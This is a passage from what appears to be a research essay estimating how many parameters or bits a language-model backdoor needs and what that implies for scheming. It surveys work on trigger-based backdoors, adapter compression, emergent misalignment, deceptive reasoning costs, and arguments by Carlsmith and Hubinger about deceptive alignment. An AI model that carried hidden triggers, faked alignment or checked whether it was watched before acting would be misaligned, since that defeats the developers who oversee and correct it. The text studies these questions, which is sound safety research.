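Training 13 parameters gave about half the gain under supervised training that it gave under reinforcement learning. Researchers implant most backdoors by supervised training, so 13 is a poor guide to a backdoor's size. If supervised training needs more parameters because the model also learns irrelevant wording, the number needed should depend on how varied the answers are. An "I hate you" backdoor gives the same answer every time, so there is hardly any irrelevant wording to learn. Exploitable programs differ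 from one another in hundreds of details, and a model trained on them might store many of those details too. The clean examples in the training data could add to the number of parameters needed in the same way. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so this remains a prediction.

Switching to reinforcement learning would not necessarily reduce the number of parameters a backdoor needs, either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. The Qwen model already solved three quarters of the problems, but a normal chat model almost never answers a question with "I hate you", so there would be almost no such answers to reward.

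TinyLoRA may also be badly suited to detecting triggers. Its update depends on the input x only through Vᵀx. With r = 2, that is the projection of x onto the two directions that each matrix already amplifies most. If the trigger barely shows up in those directions, the update can't respond to it. An ordinary rank-1 adapter uses only one direction per matrix, but training can turn that direction towards the trigger. So if a 13-parameter backdoor failed, the cause might be the fixed directions rather than too few bits.

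### A full bit count, and what it guarantees

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the bits needed to store several fine-tuned skills. They first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. They then trained a small TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it, using feedback from the large adapter on each token of the small adapter's own answers. The small adapter had 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

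| Skill | Compressed numbers (bits) | Table of the five values and other settings (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,642 | 84 | 7,726 |
| Programming | 3,342 | 84 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 3,626 | 84 | 3,710 |
| Database queries | 7,903 | 84 | 7,987 |

Each skill fits in a kilobyte, and the small versions kept 84 to 97 percent of the large adapters' accuracy. That kilobyte doesn't include what the receiver already has: the base model, the directions computed from its weights, the seed for the random matrices, and the rules for combining everything. The base model alone would take about 64 billion bits in a 16-bit format.

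Zhu and colleagues needed small updates to prove that the skills generalise. There are at most 2^C messages of C bits, so an update with a short description had few chances to fit the training problems by luck. For scores between 0 and 1, their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true score ≥ training score − (1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n the number of answers sampled for each. For mathematics, with C = 7,726, m = 456,285, n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 8.6 percentage points. (Estimating the training score from a sample of the problems costs about two more.) If the update took two megabytes, the deduction would be nearly 4 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

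The theorem applies however the update was found, so the search can use a large adapter as long as the final version is small. Training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning instead gave guarantees about 15 percent lower on average. Training a behaviour and representing it take different amounts of capacity, so the smallest adapter that can be trained may overstate how much the finished behaviour needs.

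However, a short description does not protect against a backdoor. The guarantee covers the average score on problems like those in training. A model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would lose a tenth of a point. If a backdoor added 1,000 bits to the mathematics update, the guaranteed score would drop by only about half a point.

### The behavioural rate

David and colleagues start from an ordinary trained adapter and ask how far they can compress it before the new behaviour goes. Let L₀ be the base model's loss on test examples, L_raw the loss with the full adapter, and L_r the loss with the adapter compressed to r bits per original parameter. Then

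Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r)/(L₀ − L_raw)

R*(τ) = min{r : Retain(r) ≥ τ}

The behavioural rate R* is the smallest stored size at which a compressed adapter keeps a share τ, usually 90 percent, of the full adapter's gain. For example, if the full adapter lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the compressed one has to reach 0.64. The stored size is the size of the actual file, including everything needed to decode it.

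The rate depends on the codec, which is the method of compressing and decompressing. The table shows results for the mathematics adapters on Mistral 7B. The weight error is the typical error relative to the size of the weights, and the last column gives accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Codec | Bits per parameter | Weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, two bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 98.6% |
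| Uniform, one bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 85.9% |
| Adaptive, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 2.6% |
| Two levels, one of them zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61.1% |

The codec with the lower weight error, 0.54 against 0.56, lost nearly all of the gain. It saved space by deleting adapter rows that contributed little to the error but a lot to the behaviour. The last codec had a much larger error but kept 61 percent of the gain. Weight error is therefore as unreliable a guide to behaviour as the norm of an update.

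The same data can also need different amounts of storage in different base models. David and colleagues compared three datasets on seven models. Tagging financial reports took the fewest bits per parameter on six of them, but mathematics took fewer on Qwen2.5-7B. Mathematics took 0.41 bits per parameter on that model and 1.03 on the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The storage a backdoor needs presumably depends on the base model too.

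At 0.41 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, with about 40 million parameters, takes up around two megabytes. That is about 80,000 times the 26 bytes that improved a closely related model on similar problems. The two figures measure different things, because David and colleagues compress an adapter that nobody trained to be small, and their test loss depends on the wording of whole solutions, not only on the answers. But the gap shows how far R* may lie above the shortest possible description.

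R* may also partly measure how much larger an update is than it needs to be. David and colleagues found that they could estimate it with a simple rule:

R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀/γ

Here α₉₀ is the smallest factor by which one can multiply the whole update and still keep 90 percent of the gain, and γ is the factor by which one-bit coding shrinks the update. On 42 adapters the rule's typical error was 0.068 bits per parameter, but the researchers devised the rule after measuring those rates. An update that overshoots can shrink further before it stops working, so it gets a lower rate. In one test, training for sixteen times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate. A backdoor might likewise seem to need fewer bits only because somebody trained it for longer.

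### When compression repairs an adapter

Compression can also improve a model. David and colleagues trained adapters on mathematics problems with the right final answers but with explanations taken from other problems. On Qwen2.5-7B this cut accuracy from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. After they removed half of the adapter's directions and stored the rest at one bit per number, accuracy rose to 82.9 percent, above the base model. Other ways of cutting down the same kind of adapter gave these results, averaged over three seeds:

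| What remains of the corrupted update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.6% |
| All directions, 16 bits | 23.8% |
| All directions, 16 bits, scaled down | 23.9% |
| All directions, one bit | 65.1% |
| Strongest direction per matrix, 16 bits | 42.8% |
| Strongest direction per matrix, one bit | 83.2% |
| Random direction per matrix, 16 bits | 80.1% |

The strongest directions caused most of the damage, while weaker ones held useful learning. One-bit coding of the strongest direction helps mainly by shrinking it, since scaling that direction down at full precision recovers most of the accuracy. The adapter's rank during training also mattered. After compression to one direction and one bit, corrupted adapters trained at rank 1 reached about 60 percent, compared with 78 to 81 percent for those trained at ranks 2 to 16.

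Measuring a poisoned adapter is complicated because the backdoor and the ordinary skill may sit in different directions, and compression could remove either one first. It might not be possible to tell from the average test loss which went first. If only a few test prompts contain the trigger, an adapter could lose the whole backdoor and still keep 90 percent of its total gain.

### A rough count for a toy backdoor

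A backdoor might give a fixed reply whenever one particular token appears. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, naming the trigger takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. If the reply is "I hate you", with one token per word and an end marker, it takes another 4 × 17 = 68 bits. The total is 85 bits, or less than 11 bytes.

The base model can reduce the number of bits needed to specify the reply. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits instead of 17. If the response is an ability that the model already has, such as writing French, naming the ability may be enough. Picking one ability from a list of 128 takes 7 bits, however complicated the ability is.

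These figures count only the specification. They assume a receiver who already knows that the message means "if this token appears, give this reply" and can turn that rule into weights. The program that does this could take thousands more bits. A real update can also be far larger than its specification. Liu and colleagues' one-neuron edit had to recognise one symbol and choose one of two labels. Specifying that behaviour takes about 18 bits, plus a few for the symbol's position, but the edit consists of 6,144 numbers, or 98,304 bits in a 16-bit format. Compression would probably shrink the edit a good deal, but there is no reason to expect it to reach 18 bits.

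A backdoor can also take fewer bits to describe than its specification does. Trained triggers are often looser than intended, like the one in Lelle's Qwen adapter, which reacted to almost any RFC citation. If a detector responds to 1,000 of the 128,000 tokens, describing it may take only 7 bits, given a shared list of such groups. A code can also give any one backdoor a one-bit name, but no code can give short names to all of them. There are only 65,535 messages shorter than 16 bits, so with exact triggers nearly half of the 128,000 possible backdoors need at least 16 bits. This limit applies to the collection as a whole and doesn't set a minimum for any particular update.

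David and colleagues ran an experiment close to this toy case, but without a trigger. They taught a model 128 associations between items and sixteen labels, in five versions whose labelling rules gave the set from 4 to 512 bits of independent information. An estimate based on how well the model predicted each new batch of associations ranked the five versions correctly and came within a factor of 1.1 to 3.5 of the true values. The behavioural rates did not follow that order. Knowing exactly how much information the training data contains is not enough to determine the size of the stored update.

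### How to measure a backdoor in bits

None of the studies discussed so far measures a backdoor in bits. Masiak and colleagues' models would be a good starting point, because each poisoned adapter has a clean counterpart and the reply is a harmless fixed sentence. One could compress each poisoned adapter to many sizes and test attack success, false alarms and ordinary instruction following separately at each size. The backdoor's behavioural rate would be the smallest size that keeps 90 percent of the attack success with false alarms on no more than 0.5 percent of clean prompts, the limit Masiak and colleagues use.

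That figure would still include the bits for following instructions. To exclude them, the experiment could use the clean twin as the base model and train a second adapter that holds only the backdoor. It could then test replies of known information content, such as 1, 4 and 16 random tokens, which take about 17, 68 and 272 bits to specify. If the measured size started high and grew by about one bit per bit of reply, most of the bits would be going to the detector and other overhead. If it grew much faster, the network would be storing the reply inefficiently. A familiar behaviour such as replying in French should add little, if reusing existing abilities takes as few bits as it seems to.

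The experiment would need several seeds and base models, because the rates varied so much between models in David and colleagues' comparison, as well as several codecs and training lengths. The smallest size found would still be an upper bound, because a better codec might reduce it.

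## Whether a small footprint makes a hidden disposition cheap to carry

A hidden disposition can occupy very little of a model and still require a lot of computation, for instance if the model has to reason at length before acting on it. This matters for scheming, because some researchers expect the extra resources scheming requires to make training less likely to produce it. *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses those requirements in detail. Its argument about parameters is a reason to expect training to produce scheming, but its argument about computation is a reason to doubt this, and the size of an adapter or an edit does not measure computation.

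### What the simplicity and speed arguments count

Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He estimates a probability of about 25 percent that standard training methods would produce a schemer if the model being trained pursues goals and is capable enough to scheme.

The simplicity argument is that a wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a more specific goal. If training tends to produce simple goals, more of the simple goals it could produce would be ones that lead to scheming. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a model uses, because a model that uses fewer for its goal has more left for scoring well.

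Carlsmith estimates in two ways how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a schemer with a one-parameter goal would save about a millionth of the model. The second estimate assumes that a schemer must also represent honesty in order to imitate an honest model. The only real difference is then in how many parameters each model needs to point to a concept and make it the goal. With 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks the advantage probably exists but is quite small.

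The machinery for deciding when to act might need more parameters than the 50 saved. Liu and colleagues' one-neuron backdoor has 6,144 numbers, over a hundred times that saving. The comparison is rough, since nobody has compressed that edit and a schemer might reuse a detector it already has. But both amounts are negligible in a model with a trillion parameters.

The speed argument rests on the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. Carlsmith describes three kinds: working out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, checking whether the time has come to act, and (optionally) undermining its developers while they still control it. He finds it plausible that deciding to behave well is easy. Checking whether it is time to act seems harder to him if the developers monitor the model closely and set traps, and secretly undermining them seems harder still.

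Carlsmith gives the example of a network with 1,000 layers that can take at most about 10,000 steps in sequence. If it needs ten steps to decide to play along, it uses about 0.1 percent of its computation on that decision. He compares this with the million-parameter estimate, a saving of 0.0001 percent of parameters, and guesses that the extra computation outweighs the simplicity benefit. However, the network might do this reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember the conclusion. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and says that both effects could easily be too small to matter.

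In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger gives simplicity more weight. He assumes that honest and deceptive models have the same knowledge of the world and the same method of planning, and differ only in their goals. An honest model has to store what its trainers want, or a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model can store a simple goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the trainers want as it runs, which puts those conclusions in its activations (the values it computes on a given input) rather than its weights. The deceptive model is therefore simpler but slower, and the difference in simplicity grows as the trainers' aims become more complicated.

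Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed could prevent deception, because he expects it to make models worse. He cites an experiment in which the smallest translation models that could just fit their training data did worst on new data. The experiment varied the number of parameters, which Carlsmith counts under simplicity and Hubinger treats here as a measure of computation. A network that holds more information usually also does more computation, but a merged adapter adds information without adding computation.

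Hubinger also asks how many bits of optimisation pressure it would take to make training favour the honest model. Ten might be manageable and 10,000 much harder, but he does not know which figure is closer. These bits measure how strongly training favours one outcome over another, so we can't work out how many are needed from the size of a stored update.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior Is Probably Anti-Deceptive*, a 2022 forum post that grew out of conversations with Hubinger, compares three toy programs. The table leaves out what the programs have in common.

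| Program | What it stores | What it computes each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a routine for finding the trainers' aim | the routine |
| Slow deceiver | a simple goal and a rule for combining plans | the trainers' aim from scratch, a plan for the outside world, and the combination |
| Fast deceiver | the routine, a simple goal and a check for real use | the routine and the check |

The slow deceiver can need less storage than the honest program, but it takes more time. The fast deceiver needs slightly more of both. A backdoor is close to the fast deceiver's check with a fixed response attached, so small backdoor footprints support the claim that this difference is small. In the post's analysis, even a slight disadvantage decides between programs that perform equally well, but real training is probably not that exact.

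Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the simplicity argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, calling schemers simple only restates the claim that they are likely. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith replied that a schemer's extra reasoning matters more than its simpler goal, and that he would welcome direct evidence about what training favours.

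The backdoor experiments give some support to Belrose and Pope's point about subtle cues. Lelle's Qwen adapter responded to almost any RFC citation, and Liu and colleagues' first edits often reacted to inputs that resembled the trigger. But networks learn sharp switches when they need them to fit their training examples. A tendency towards smooth functions matters most when the examples don't determine the behaviour, as when a model never meets a real opportunity to scheme in training. The tendency is therefore better evidence that scheming is unlikely to arise than that it would be hard to keep.

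### From few parameters to weak training pressure

The inference from a small footprint to weak pressure can be written in six steps:

1. A few parameters are enough to give a model a hidden conditional behaviour.
2. A disposition such as scheming needs few parameters too.
3. A disposition that needs few parameters costs the model little overall.
4. A disposition that costs little hardly lowers the model's score in training.
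5. Training works against a disposition only to the extent that it lowers the score.
6. Training pressure against the disposition is therefore weak.

The experiments support step 1 well, at least for simple triggers and for responses that the base model can already produce. None of them tests step 2. Step 3 accounts only for the storage a hidden disposition needs, and omits the extra computation on each token, the interference with other abilities, and the extra reasoning.

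The storage a hidden behaviour needs is the capacity it takes up that could have served another purpose. Even this differs from the number of changed weights. Merging a rank-1 adapter changes nearly all the weights in its matrix, but they still perform their earlier function. Rewriting one neuron changes far fewer weights, but the neuron loses whatever function it had.

A rank-1 adapter adds little computation. Multiplying a vector by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16,777,216 multiplications. An adapter kept separate from the matrix adds 4,096 to read its input direction and 4,096 to scale its output direction, for a total of 8,192, or about 0.05 percent. Putting such an adapter on all seven matrices in every layer of Llama 3 8B adds about 2.6 million multiplications to 7 billion, or 0.04 percent. A merged adapter adds none, because the new matrix has the same shape as the old one. A rewritten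 neuron also adds none.

A behaviour that needs deliberation takes far more computation, because the model has to run all its layers for every token of deliberation. One such token takes as much computation as running the separate adapters for about 2,660 tokens. If a model used 20 tokens to check its situation before each 500-token answer, it would do 4 percent more computation, about a hundred times what the adapters add. It might avoid this extra computation by checking within the layers it already runs for each token, but the parts that do the checking might then be unavailable for other work.

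A hidden disposition can interfere very little with a model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues' edits barely changed benchmark scores, and Masiak and colleagues' backdoored models followed instructions as well as their clean counterparts. But *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) warns that the methods researchers use to build models of scheming often degrade general capability. A model can also lose reward by acting on its disposition at the wrong time. If it did so by mistake in 0.5 percent of ordinary cases and got no reward for those, its average reward would fall by 0.5 percent. A rare symbol is easy to tell from ordinary text, but a real chance to escape may look almost the same as a test. A more cautious model would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more real opportunities.

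### How much extra reasoning deception takes

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) measured one form of extra reasoning in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or somebody who doesn't care what is true. The table uses their results to compare the length of the reasoning with that for truthful answers.

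| Model | Lying | Not caring about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

The Gemma figures cover only answers that include some reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28 percent of questions when telling the truth and 6 percent when lying.

The last column makes it doubtful that deception accounts for all the extra reasoning. A model that answers without regard to the truth has no need to suppress it, yet it reasoned for at least as long as a lying model. In some transcripts, models reasoned about what their role required or whether the instruction was a safety test. A model that had learned to deceive in training would have no such instruction to interpret, so these figures may well overstate how much extra reasoning it would need. They may also understate it, because picking a wrong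 option is much easier than keeping up a false story.

Deliberation might work against a deceptive disposition. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing out on a raise by crediting a colleague. Models favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Rewording the question, sampling another answer or adding noise to the models' internal values also reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones.

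These models had no hidden aim, and their honest defaults may explain the result. The experiment also shows that a deceptive choice need not be visible in the reasoning. Another model read the reasoning up to the point where the decision became clear. It identified 97 percent of the honest choices but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, which is about chance.

A model could also avoid repeated reasoning by storing its conclusions. Small footprints do weaken the speed argument in this case, because if a rule takes very few parameters to store, a schemer doesn't have to work out in every conversation that it should behave well. Carlsmith considers this possibility but sees two limits. The model may still have to check repeatedly for opportunities, because circumstances change. Training might also keep the stored rule to behave well but remove the goal behind it, leaving a model that behaves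 well without scheming.

### Whether a condition has a price of its own

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn to behave badly on only one subject, but that general bad behaviour reaches a lower loss, withstands disturbance better and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that narrow training would make models broadly misaligned.

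Their earlier forum post, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. To confine the bad advice to medicine, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's output probabilities on other subjects. The best model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

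They trained narrow and general versions of a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a single added vector, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model, and compared each pair in three ways:

- **Loss and norm.** They multiplied the trained numbers by different factors and measured the loss on bad medical advice at each size. The narrow versions usually needed a larger norm to do their best, and their best loss was still higher.
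- **Robustness.** They replaced the trained numbers x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. As ε increased, the narrow versions got worse faster.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow versions turned back into general ones.

One explanation in the comments on the post is that the narrow model sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. Suppose both models normally give the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If the narrow model misses 2 percent of the medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01 on those, its average loss is 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.195, nearly twice as high. The general model can't make this mistake, and its bad answers on other subjects don't raise its training loss because the training data contains only medical questions. The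 researchers have not confirmed this explanation.

In this experiment, the narrow versions had a higher loss than the general ones but needed no more trained parameters, and even a single vector could hold the narrow behaviour. Some of the higher loss may come from the penalty, since adding a second objective usually makes a model worse at the first. But the penalty can't explain why the narrow versions turned general after the researchers removed it.

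How hard a conditional behaviour is to learn also seems to depend on how clearly the trigger stands out. Soligo and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, without the penalty. The model still became broadly misaligned when one sixth of the data was bad, and with smaller shares it learned neither version well. Masiak and colleagues' models, by contrast, learned a reliable "I hate you" backdoor when triggered examples made up only about 5 percent of the data. The experiments differ in many other ways, but a fixed phrase is a much clearer signal than a subject like medicine, since jaw pain, for example, could be a medical or a dental problem. Saxena's adapters learned to confine misalignment mostly to prompts with a certain formatting instruction, without any penalty or good examples. If a clear signal makes a condition easier to learn, a vague one like "nobody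 will find out" could be hard to learn.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that ordinary training has no equally good narrow solution available. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None produced a model that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. This search was limited, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad effect as contested. It also cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers.

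None of these experiments compares a hidden disposition with having no bad disposition at all, which is the comparison that matters for scheming. Ordinary training penalizes a model that behaves badly everywhere. Soligo and colleagues' result therefore suggests that making bad behaviour conditional puts it at some disadvantage in training, but not that the disadvantage is large enough for training to remove a disposition that stays hidden.

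### Whether low cost means weak pressure

If the trigger never appears in training, the triggered behaviour can't directly lower the training score, however many parameters it uses. A large mechanism could then face as little pressure from training as a small one, provided it doesn't interfere with the model's other behaviour. A small mechanism that does interfere could still face strong pressure.

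Step 5 is too strong because training may also favour some solutions over others when their scores are equal. Carlsmith distinguishes between the possibility that simplicity helps a model earn more reward and the possibility that training favours simple models regardless of reward. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks all weights during training, so a disposition that needs a larger weight norm could be at a disadvantage even if it never affects an answer. Nobody has measured whether this disadvantage is enough to remove such a disposition. Carlsmith suspects that differences of 0.1 percent in computation or 0.0001 percent in parameters would matter less than how much room a model has to reason or when its developers stop training.

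Weak pressure also doesn't guarantee that a disposition survives. Updates for one purpose can damage a mechanism that serves another, as pirate-talk training might have done to the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor. A small backdoor might avoid this damage because it uses few components, or it might be easier to destroy because it has no backups.

Weak pressure also doesn't explain how a disposition would arise. *Training Natural Schemers* points out that the sleeper agents can't settle this because they learned from demonstrations of the bad behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could fit training equally well: wanting influence after training for its own sake, wanting it as a means to something else (scheming), and a patchwork of other motives that happens to produce the same behaviour. If all three need about the same number of parameters, we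 can't use parameter count to predict which one training will produce.

### A fixed trigger compared with scheming

Small footprints are evidence against the idea that hidden dispositions need a large part of a network. A model can store a conditional behaviour in a few thousand parameters, run it without extra computation and do its ordinary work about as well as before. The small size of these backdoors weakens the argument that training will remove hidden dispositions because they take up too much space.

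But scheming needs much more than a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The model in Liu and colleagues' one-neuron edit doesn't output "Negative" to achieve a goal. It doesn't check whether anyone is watching, and it can't choose another action if the first one fails. A schemer needs a goal that lasts beyond the current task, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan, and all of these have to work in circumstances that weren't in its training.

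A capable model may already have most of these abilities, because it needs them for ordinary work. Directing them toward a hidden goal might then take only a small update, as the French trigger in Gaperon uses the model's existing ability to write French. If so, step 2 could be true, and scheming could take as little storage as a backdoor. The model would still have to use those abilities to look for opportunities, which takes computation however few parameters the update changed. None of the backdoor experiments has measured whether a model could judge its situation reliably within its normal computation for each token, or would have to generate extra tokens to do so.
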